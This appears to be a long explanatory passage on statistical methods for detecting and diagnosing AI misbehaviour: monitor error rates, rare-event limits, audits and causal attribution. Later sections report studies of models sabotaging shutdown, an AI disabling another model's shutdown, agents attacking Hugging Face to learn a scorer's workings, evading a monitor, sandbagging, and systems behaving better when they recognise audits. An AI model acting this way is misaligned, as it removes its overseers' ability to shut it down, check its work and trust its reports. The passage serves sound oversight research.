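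In the constructed example, the second stage receives 90 bad sessions and about 10,000 normal ones. If it confirms 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the normal ones, 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, but the miss rate also rises from 10% to 19% because both stages must now flag a bad session.

The calculation assumes that the second stage is as accurate on flagged sessions as on ordinary ones. In practice, the normal sessions that reach it look unusual, and whatever misled the first stage may also mislead the second. If the second stage wrongly confirmed half of these normal sessions, there would be about 5,000 false flags and 81 correct ones, a precision of 1.6%. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's error rates on sessions that the first stage has flagged.

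Naagarajan and Streif compared the activation detector with the text-similarity detector on 144 failed runs, with each detector at a 10% false positive rate. Both detectors flagged 62 of the failures, and both missed 36. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 24.

If a flag required both detectors to agree, power would be 43%, compared with 56% for the activation detector alone and 62.5% for the text detector alone. The effect on precision depends on how often their false alarms overlap, and 21 successful runs are too few to measure this. If 5% of runs fail, precision would be about 69% if the false alarms are independent. It would be about 18% if they always coincide, below the text detector's 25%.

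A second stage is most useful when it has different evidence from the first. In these tests, success depended on the final state of a database, so a reviewer who could inspect it would catch mistakes that both detectors made because they saw only the agent's behaviour. A second language model reading the same transcript may repeat the first one's error.

### When the baseline goes stale

Measured error rates hold only while the baseline represents normal behaviour. In the earlier example where normal scores rose by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate went from 1% to 3.4%. With a million sessions a month, false flags would increase from 10,000 to about 34,000.

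Naagarajan and Streif tested a stale baseline by raising the agent's temperature from 0 to 0.7. The area under the ROC curve was 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a new one. The comparison used only 150 runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The area would also stay the same if every score rose by the same amount, but a fixed threshold would then flag many more normal runs.

An operator can watch for a stale baseline by tracking the share of sessions flagged. When anomalies are rare, nearly all flags are false, so this share is almost equal to the false positive rate. If it triples in a month, a stale baseline is a more likely explanation than a wave of bad sessions, but the operator should check a sample of the new flags before changing the threshold.

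An operator who regularly replaces the baseline with recent sessions should also keep the original, because comparing new sessions with both can reveal a slowly developing problem.

### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a monitor for its internal coding agents had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

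These counts set an upper limit on the false positive rate for such alerts. Even if every alert was false and there were only ten million trajectories, the rate would be about 0.01%. That is close to the rate needed for half the flags to be correct in the constructed example, and far below the rates reported for most of the benchmarks above.

The counts do not show the miss rate, because a monitor that missed nearly all misbehaviour could have produced the same numbers. They also do not show precision, which would require the number of alerts that reviewers confirmed. Red-teaming alerts would need a separate count, because deliberate provocation makes bad behaviour much more common than in ordinary work. Red-teaming can also provide an estimate of the miss rate if the testers record how many of their successful provocations raised no alert, but the estimate would apply only to the kinds of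 misbehaviour they thought to provoke.

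## What it means when nothing is flagged

A test that raises no flag is evidence against an anomaly only if it would probably have flagged that anomaly. An unflagged result multiplies the odds that the anomaly is present by

miss rate / (1 − false positive rate).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% probability that a model has changed, and runs the 500-prompt refusal test, which flags a model at 16 or more refusals. If the suspected change is a rise in refusals from 2% to 4%, an unflagged result lowers that probability to 14%. If the suspected rise is only to 3%, the probability falls to 37%. If the tester suspects that the model now writes insecure code, the probability stays at 50%, because the test flags such a model no more often than a normal one.

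### Behaviour that never occurred

Some behaviours should never happen, so the tester looks for a single case. Suppose 3,000 independent trials contain none. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 0.1%. After n trials without an occurrence, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

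A behaviour that never appears in 3,000 trials could still occur in 0.1% of uses, which is 1,000 times a day at a million uses a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses would occur 100 times a day, and there is a 74% chance that it would not appear in 3,000 trials.

The rule assumes that the tester recognises every occurrence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough a study's detection methods were whenever it reports no harm. If a judge model recognises only half of the harmful answers, the limit after 3,000 trials doubles to 0.2%.

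An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such limits can mislead when people use them in further calculations. For example, if none of 50 harmful behaviours occurs in 3,000 trials, the upper limit for each is 0.1%, and adding the 50 limits gives 5%. The correct limit for the rate of trials with any of the 50 is also 0.1%, because no trial contained any of them.

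To estimate the expected number of occurrences, the tester needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate, chosen before the trials. In this example, a uniform prior gives 333 occurrences a day, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, gives 167. The paper recommends building the prior from what is already known, which for a model might include the rate in earlier versions.

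Detecting a rise in a rare behaviour takes many more trials than detecting a rise in a common one, because power depends mainly on the expected number of occurrences. The refusal test uses 500 prompts, with 10 refusals expected, and has about 85% power to detect a doubling. To expect 10 occurrences and get nearly the same power, a tester needs 100,000 prompts for a behaviour that normally occurs once in 10,000 prompts, and 10 million for one that occurs once in a million.

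### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

A prompt that gets a harmless answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

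Angell and colleagues estimate these low probabilities with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its activations and sample answers from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They count harmless answers as zero and average over all answers to get the estimate.

In a constructed example, the copy answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. A sample of 500 answers from the copy contains about 100 harmful ones and gives an estimate of 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000, for the original's rate of harmful answers. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

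The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and took 10 to 20 times fewer. Nobody has checked the lowest estimates this way, because 10,000 samples will rarely contain a one-in-a-million event. The method also requires the model's weights and a reliable judge.

The estimates vary greatly with wording. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A tester who tries one wording many times can therefore learn very little about the others.

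In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a set far larger than the one tested. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

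Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000.

In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

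Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers who adapt to the model will violate this assumption. It also assumes that the linear trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, but a popular model receives billions of prompts.

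### Why no test catches everything

A tester might hope to avoid choosing an anomaly by using a test with good power against all of them. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that no such test exists. Suppose the distribution of behaviour can change in many unrelated (mathematically, orthogonal) directions. For any test with a false positive rate of α,

Σ (powerᵢ − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

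Here powerᵢ is the power to detect a change of size K in direction i, where K is measured relative to the sampling noise. The sum is over all directions.

For α = 5% and K = 2, the right-hand side is 2.55. A test designed for one direction can have 64% power against a change of this size. But no test can reach 55% power in more than ten directions, and the average power across 10,000 directions is at most 6.6%, barely above the 5% false positive rate.

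The limit arises because the flagging decision has a variance of at most α(1 − α) when the model is behaving normally. A test has power in a given direction only if its decision correlates with the evidence for a change in that direction. The evidence for each direction is independent of the evidence for the others, so this small variance limits all the correlations jointly.

As the sample grows, a consistent test will eventually detect any given change, but at every sample size some changes are too small to detect reliably.

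Janssen advises testers to learn which changes their tests detect best and to choose a test that suits their priorities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, is most sensitive to shifts in the median. A backdoor that affects one conversation in a thousand hardly moves the median, so this test would probably miss it. A tester can check this by planting known anomalies in the data and counting how many the test flags.

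Machine learning has similar results for *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising cases unlike the training data. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), perfect detection is impossible in general if normal and unfamiliar cases can look the same. The paper also gives a detector for cases at least a fixed distance from normal ones. Ordinary-looking text from an altered model would not meet that condition.

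### When the whole passes and a part fails

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated audits that certify an AI deployment if its failure rate is below 5%. The auditor checks 400 random cases and passes the deployment if at most 11 of them are failures. A deployment that fails exactly 5% of the time has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

In one set of simulations, a subgroup of users gets failures 15% of the time, three times the permitted rate, and everyone else gets them 2% of the time.

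| Subgroup's share of traffic | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing, 400 cases | Chance of passing, 1,600 cases | Random cases needed to certify the subgroup too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 85% | Almost 100% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 63% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 33% | 91% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4% | 9% | 1,560 |

*The last column gives an acceptable subgroup, with a 2% failure rate, an 80% chance of passing.*

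A larger audit makes a pass more likely because the true overall failure rate is below 5%. In a sample of 400 cases, about four come from a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases, and there is a 55% chance that none of the subgroup's failures appear. If 3,000 random trials contain no failures, only about 30 of them come from such a subgroup, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its failure rate is about 10%.

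Most of the 31,200 cases come from users outside the subgroup. If the auditor can identify the subgroup in advance and sample from it directly, 312 cases are enough. The auditor can't do this for a subgroup that nobody thought to define.

The lack of an alarm from a monitor can be just as weak evidence as a passed audit. deVadoss also simulated 2,000 streams of 2,000 cases, in which the failure rate rose from 2% halfway through. When it rose to 20%, a betting test raised the alarm in every stream, after 55 cases on average. When it rose to 8%, still well above the permitted 5%, the test raised the alarm in only 45% of streams, with an average delay of 490 cases. If an operator initially thought a rise to 8% was as likely as no change, they would still have to give the rise a probability of more than a third after 1,000 cases without an alarm.

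These simulations use invented failure rates and no language models. They show how the procedures perform under the stated conditions, but not how often real deployments have failing subgroups.

### Systems that behave differently under test

A test's measured power, including power estimated from planted anomalies, applies only to systems that behave the same way in the test as in use. deVadoss simulated a system that fails 6% of the time in use but 60% less often on cases it recognises as part of an audit. If it recognises none of the cases, a 400-case audit wrongly passes it 0.2% of the time. This rises to 8.7% if it recognises half of them and 74% if it recognises them all.

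As a remedy, deVadoss proposes auditing real traffic. Before the system handles any cases, the auditor secretly selects some at random and publishes an encrypted record of the selection that nobody can read or alter. Afterwards, the auditor reveals the selection and judges those cases. The system cannot identify which cases will be judged, so the chance of a wrong pass stays at 0.2%. This works only if someone can still judge the outcomes later, and the audit may come too late to prevent serious harm.

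If a system may be hiding something, the tester has to consider at least three hypotheses. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest, to deceive clumsily so that the test always catches it, or to deceive so well that the test never does. The test finds nothing:

| Hypothesis | Probability before the test | Probability after no deception is found |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Clumsy deception | 1/3 | 0 |
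| Hidden deception | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When the test flags nothing, the probability of hidden deception rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the total probability of deception falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The test had a 1/3 chance of finding deception, which would have raised the total to 1, and a 2/3 chance of finding nothing, which lowers it to 1/2. The average of these two totals, weighted by their chances, equals the original 2/3, as the rules of probability require.

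A test that flags nothing makes hidden deception more likely relative to clumsy deception, but not relative to honesty. The tester's level of concern should therefore depend on how plausible hidden deception was beforehand. If the starting probabilities are 90% for honesty, 8% for clumsy deception and 2% for hidden deception, the same result raises the probability of hidden deception only to 2.2%, and that of honesty to 97.8%.

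Comparing models of different sizes can provide evidence that a single test cannot. Larger models are usually more capable, so if the skills needed for deception increase with size and then appear to drop in the largest model, that model may be hiding them. To check, a tester could add random noise to the model's activations. Noise should not improve a real skill, so a higher score would suggest that the model had been holding back. But a model that expects to be compared with smaller ones could let its scores level off instead of dropping.

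### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

A detector that recognised deceptive intent from a model's activations could help separate honesty from hidden deception. A result with no flags would be informative only if someone had measured the detector's miss rate, which requires examples of models known to be deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have these examples.

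*Strategic deception* means that a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Behaviour that misleads people may have a simpler explanation. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned this to evade the monitor, or it may have picked up the habit without any plan. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

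Many test scenarios also involve role-play. In one from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of its posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest, but a model that believes it is writing fiction may not intend to deceive anyone.

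A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to say so under ordinary questioning. They think Gemini may have believed this, in which case its false answers were not lies.

Using the model's written reasoning to label the examples solves only part of the problem. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, so a detector could score perfectly while missing all such deception. Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may learn to deceive without writing their plans down.

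Researchers can fine-tune models to deceive, or train detectors on simple lies and hope they generalise. Smith and colleagues consider both approaches useful, but confirming that a detector generalises would require reliable examples of strategic deception. They still think a detector that can detect some deception could reduce risk. A flag from such a detector could justify a closer look at a model, but without a known miss rate, nobody can calculate how much the absence of a flag should lower the probability of deception.

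## From a flag to its cause

A flag shows that the data fit poorly with the null hypothesis and the tester's other assumptions taken together. If the refusal test raises a flag, either something improbable happened or at least one of these assumptions is wrong: the model still refuses 2% of harmless prompts, the prompts come from the same pool as before, the answers are independent, and the scorer works as it used to. The p-value can't be used to tell which of these explanations is correct.

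### Rival explanations

Each possible cause predicts different results in further tests:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Chance | The flag rarely recurs on fresh data |
| Changed prompts or users | The old model behaves the same way on the new prompts, and the new model behaves normally on the old ones |
| Changed scorer | The stored baseline answers get different scores from the current scorer |
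| Serving software or hardware | The same weights behave normally on another system |
| Altered weights | The change appears on the old prompts and on every system that runs the new weights |
| A disposition of the model, such as a wish to avoid shutdown | The behaviour persists across rewordings and after the tester removes simpler reasons for it |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a company may update a model in the same week that it attracts new users.

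### Repeating the test and checking the scorer

The easiest check is to repeat the test on fresh prompts. A normal model is flagged again 4.7% of the time, while a model whose refusal rate has risen to 4% is flagged again 85% of the time. A second flag therefore multiplies the odds of such a rise, relative to chance, by about 18. It doesn't separate the other explanations, because a faulty scorer or a harder set of prompts will produce a second flag as easily as the first.

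Next, the tester runs the current scorer on the stored baseline answers. If it used to mark 10 of 500 answers as refusals and now marks 18, the scorer has changed. Even if the count is still 10, the scorer may misclassify answers written in a new style. People can check this by labelling a random mixture of old and new answers without knowing which version of the model wrote each one.

The scoring method can greatly change how many answers count as misaligned. In *Position*, a critical review of research on human-like failures such as deception, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-off rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. High agreement between a judge model and people also doesn't guarantee that the answers can be judged reliably. DeceptionBench's developers report 97.1% agreement on their test of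 deceptive behaviour, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the ground truth needed to judge an answer.

### Changing one factor at a time

If the flag survives these checks, the tester changes one suspected factor and keeps everything else fixed. Kübler and colleagues did this after their tests flagged a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B, whose accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. All three p-values rounded to zero, but a drop that large would have given the same result whatever its cause.

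Compression alone was unlikely to explain the drop, because 4-bit compression had lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by only 1.7 points and that of a Mistral model by 0.9. Kübler and colleagues therefore ran the same compressed 70B model in the transformers software package instead of vLLM. The drop was much less severe, which points to a bug in vLLM as well as some loss from compression. They describe this as a spot check and give no figure, so how much each contributed is unknown.

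The fault seems to occur only when the compressed 70B model runs in vLLM. The original 70B model and the compressed 8B model ran in vLLM without a similar collapse, so a tester who checked vLLM with either of them would have missed the fault.

The comparison has to isolate the suspected factor. In some studies, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. That model differs from the original both in having had extra training and in having been trained on harmful data. To separate the two, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological themes. To attribute misaligned answers to harmful examples, a study needs to find a rate clearly above those from a comparison of this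 kind.

### How Anthropic traced three faults

Overlapping causes are harder to separate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how users began to complain in early August 2025 that the company's Claude models had got worse. An investigation found three faults, all in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
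- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer.
- New code for choosing tokens, released at about the same time, exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

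Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting. The company says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first fault would also have been hard to detect because it affected a small share of requests. In a constructed example where 0.8% of requests are misrouted and these fail 20 percentage points more often than others, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 points. Kübler and colleagues' power formula implies that a test would need about 380,000 questions to detect this drop with 95% power if 9% of scores flip.

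The timing of complaints did little to identify the cause, because the company made three relevant changes between 25 and 29 August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Users' descriptions of specific problems were more useful. For instance, Thai characters in an English answer suggest a fault in how tokens are chosen.

Comparing platforms can also help narrow down the cause. The second and third faults did not affect people who used Claude through other companies' platforms. If those platforms ran the same weights, a change in the weights should have affected them too.

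Engineers reproduced the compiler bug with a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. The two runs differed only in the hardware and the compilation for it. The bug was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A few failed attempts to reproduce such a fault are weak evidence that it is absent.

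### Why randomisation supports a causal claim

It is tempting to look for a cause by comparing flagged cases with unflagged ones. In this constructed example, a monitor flags 1% of short sessions and 5% of long ones, whichever server runs them:

| | Short sessions | Long sessions | Flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old server | 9,000 | 1,000 | 140 | 1.4% |
| New server | 1,000 | 9,000 | 460 | 4.6% |

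The new server ran 77% of the flagged sessions and 49% of the unflagged ones, but it has no effect on whether a session is flagged. The percentages differ because the operator sends it most of the long sessions, which are flagged more often.

If the operator assigned each session to a server by coin toss, both servers would get about the same mix of session lengths, and the monitor would flag about 3% of sessions on each. Comparing long sessions only with other long sessions would also solve this problem, but only because someone recorded the length. A coin toss is unrelated to anything about the session, so it also balances unrecorded differences, apart from chance variation. The p-value allows for that variation, so a significant difference between randomly assigned groups is evidence that the assignment caused it.

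The operator has to randomise the right unit. Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up requests to the same server as the first, so an experiment on a system like that should randomise whole conversations and count each as one case.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, provide a test for the effect of any change that a tester can make to a prompt or a model. The null hypothesis is that the change has no effect on the distribution of answers. For a changed prompt, the test works as follows:

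1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. Calculate the similarities between pairs of original answers, and those between original and new answers.
4. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions that runs from zero to a fixed maximum.
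5. Shuffle the 2k answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the divergence each time.

The shuffles give a p-value as in the earlier permutation tests. The tester has to shuffle the answers, not the similarities, because similarities that share an answer are correlated and so not exchangeable.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues added a role-play instruction to a healthcare question. They expected medical roles such as doctor or nurse to make little difference and roles such as comedian or child to make more. GPT-4 partly fitted this expectation, showing significant shifts for two of the four non-medical roles and none of the four medical ones. Gemma-2-9B showed the opposite pattern, with significant shifts for three medical roles and no non-medical ones. Across nine models and eight roles, 18 of the 72 tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with about four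 expected by chance alone.

The test identifies the tester's change as the cause if nothing else differs between the two groups. If the tester sends all the original prompts first and the provider switches servers halfway through, the tester may attribute the server's effect to the instruction. Sending the prompts in random order prevents this.

A significant result does not identify which part of the change to the prompt mattered or how it works inside the model. An added role also makes the prompt longer, so to isolate the role's effect, a tester should compare it with a neutral instruction of the same length. A result that is not significant means only that the test found no shift in the similarities. The answers may still differ in ways that the embedding does not capture.

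### Dividing a change among several causes

When several factors have changed, a tester may want to know how much each one contributed. Formal attribution methods start from a causal diagram, which shows what influences what, and replace the old version of each factor with the new one in turn.

In the earlier example, a model refused 1.5% of English prompts and 6.5% of others, and the English share of prompts fell from 90% to 70%. Suppose an update also raised the refusal rate for other languages to 8.5%. The overall rate would be:

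| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| New prompts | 3.0% | 3.6% |

*Constructed example.*

The total rise is 1.6 percentage points. If the tester changes the prompts first, the prompts account for 1.0 points and the model for 0.6. If the tester changes the model first, the prompts account for 1.4 points and the model for 0.2. The usual solution is to average over both orders, giving 1.2 points to the prompts and 0.4 to the model. These averages are called *Shapley values*, and they always add up to the total change. With more factors, the method averages over every possible order.

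The result is causal only if the diagram is right. If the update made the model better at other languages and so attracted more people who speak them, part of the change in prompts is an effect of the update, but the calculation counts it separately and so understates the update's effect. Unrecorded factors cause the opposite error. If the new users also ask about more sensitive topics, the refusal rate for their languages rises even if the model stays the same, and a calculation based on past traffic will attribute the rise to the model. The method also needs enough data to estimate how each factor behaves when combined with old and new versions of the others.

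A tester who still has the old model can avoid some of these problems by running that model on the new prompts and the new model on the old prompts. The tester can then measure all four figures in the table by experiment instead of inferring them from traffic.

An average can still hide how the causes interact. If, in the 70B case, compression alone lowered accuracy by 2 points, vLLM alone had no effect, and the two together lowered it by 39, the Shapley values would be 20.5 points for compression and 18.5 for vLLM. An engineer would learn more from the four separate accuracies, which would show that nearly all of the loss occurs only when both are used.

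### Intervening inside the model

If the cause lies in the weights, a tester can look for the internal activity that produces the behaviour. A probe or a mechanistic anomaly detector may show that certain activations accompany the behaviour, but those activations could be a by-product rather than the cause. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes on honest behaviour that resembled deception, including sarcasm, wrong answers given as part of a game, and translations of another speaker's lies. The probes often classified these examples as deceptive.

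To support a causal claim, the tester must alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study of refusals in several open-weight models as a good example. The researchers found a direction in the activations, meaning a particular combination of their values, that seemed to control refusals. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful prompts, while their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Without the benchmark results, general damage to the models could have explained the change.

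A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour may not be the best one for controlling it. The failure weakens the claim that the direction causes the behaviour, but the direction may still be useful for detection.

### Claims about motive

A claim about motive goes further, since it says what the model was trying to achieve. Gupta and colleagues argue that studies of deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour often make such claims on the strength of the behaviour alone. They separate three kinds of evidence:

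- *Behavioural evidence* shows what a model does and how often, in a stated setting.
- *Functional evidence* shows that the behaviour has a consistent effect relevant to safety, such as misleading real users, across realistic variations.
- *Causal-mechanistic evidence* shows why the behaviour happens, through interventions that test rival explanations.

A statistical flag is behavioural evidence. According to Gupta and colleagues, claims about intent need the causal kind.

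In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Some models sabotaged it even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. A drive to survive would explain the sabotage, but so would an attempt to finish the problems.

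Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up that varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown:

| Setting | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
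| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

*Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 episodes per row.*

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including looking at the files or trying to submit answers early, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

The researchers controlled the instructions, so the experiment gives strong evidence that the wording affects compliance. It is less clear which part of the wording mattered, because the version with 100% compliance also told the model more clearly which command to run. The last row of the table supports the view that the model resisted because its task was unfinished. Google DeepMind concludes that this setting provides little evidence of a survival drive, but does not rule out a mild preference for survival.

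A critic who replied to the post accepted the results but interpreted them differently. In the critic's view, the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and explicit instructions merely outweigh that reasoning. Developers cannot write an instruction for every harmful shortcut, so the reasoning remains a concern even if the model has no wish to survive.

The results also vary between models and prompts. Google DeepMind's clearer instructions stopped the resistance in o3 and o4-mini too, in 500 episodes each. But when Palisade told models to put shutdown above any other instruction, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. In Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, models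 obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

Goal-related wording does not explain every case of sabotage. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the model's goals. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz left out such wording, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials where the two had a good past relationship. Gemini could still have been responding to the story about that relationship or playing a role.

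### Inferring motive without an experiment

After a real incident, investigators may have only records to work from. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. An obvious explanation is that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

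METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they had shared. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes, so they had little need to steal them. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained another way. They hoped records on Hugging Face would help them get past this check.

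The explanation fits the evidence, but METR could not test it by experiment because it had no access to the main model involved. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. Rerunning the model with only solvable tasks would show how much the impossible ones contributed to the cheating.

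The records have weaknesses too. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR would want to know, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned measures would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

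### Scores below chance

A model that deliberately gives wrong answers can score lower than one that guesses. On a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average. A tester who flags scores of 17 or lower would wrongly flag a guessing model 3.8% of the time.

A score this low suggests that the model has information about the answers, because avoiding correct options more often than chance requires some way to recognise them. If the model knows 40 answers, avoids all of them and guesses the rest, it will score 15 on average, and the test will flag it about 78% of the time. If the model instead hides its knowledge by guessing at random, the test will flag it no more often than a model that knows nothing.

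Three innocent explanations can produce the same result:

- The answer key may be wrong. If an error shifts every correct letter by one, so that A becomes B, an honest model that knows 80 answers and guesses the rest will score about 5.
- The model may favour one position. If it always chooses A and only 15 of the correct answers are A, it will score 15 without knowing anything.
- The questions may exploit common misconceptions, so that an honest but misinformed model chooses the wrong options.

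The tester can check for position bias by shuffling the options for each question and repeating the test. A model that always chooses A will then score about 25%. The tester can check the questions and the key by having an expert answer a sample and giving the full set to a second model that has no reason to underperform. If the second model also scores below chance, there is probably an error in the questions or the key.

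If the low score remains after these checks, the reason for it is still unknown, since the prompt may have led the model to play an ignorant character. The tester could then run the questions with randomly assigned prompts, some of which say that a high score will lead to restrictions on the model. A lower score with those prompts than with the others would show that the stated consequences affect the model's answers.

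### Acting before the cause is known

Finding a cause can take weeks, and an operator may have to act before then. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the code change for that model as a precaution.

Acting makes sense when

probability of a real problem × chance that the action fixes it × harm prevented > cost of the action.

In a constructed example, a fault would do 20 times as much harm as reversing an update. If the reversal is certain to fix the fault, the operator should reverse the update when the probability of a fault is above 5%. If the reversal has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold is 10%. Reversible actions that do little harm therefore need much less evidence than permanent ones.

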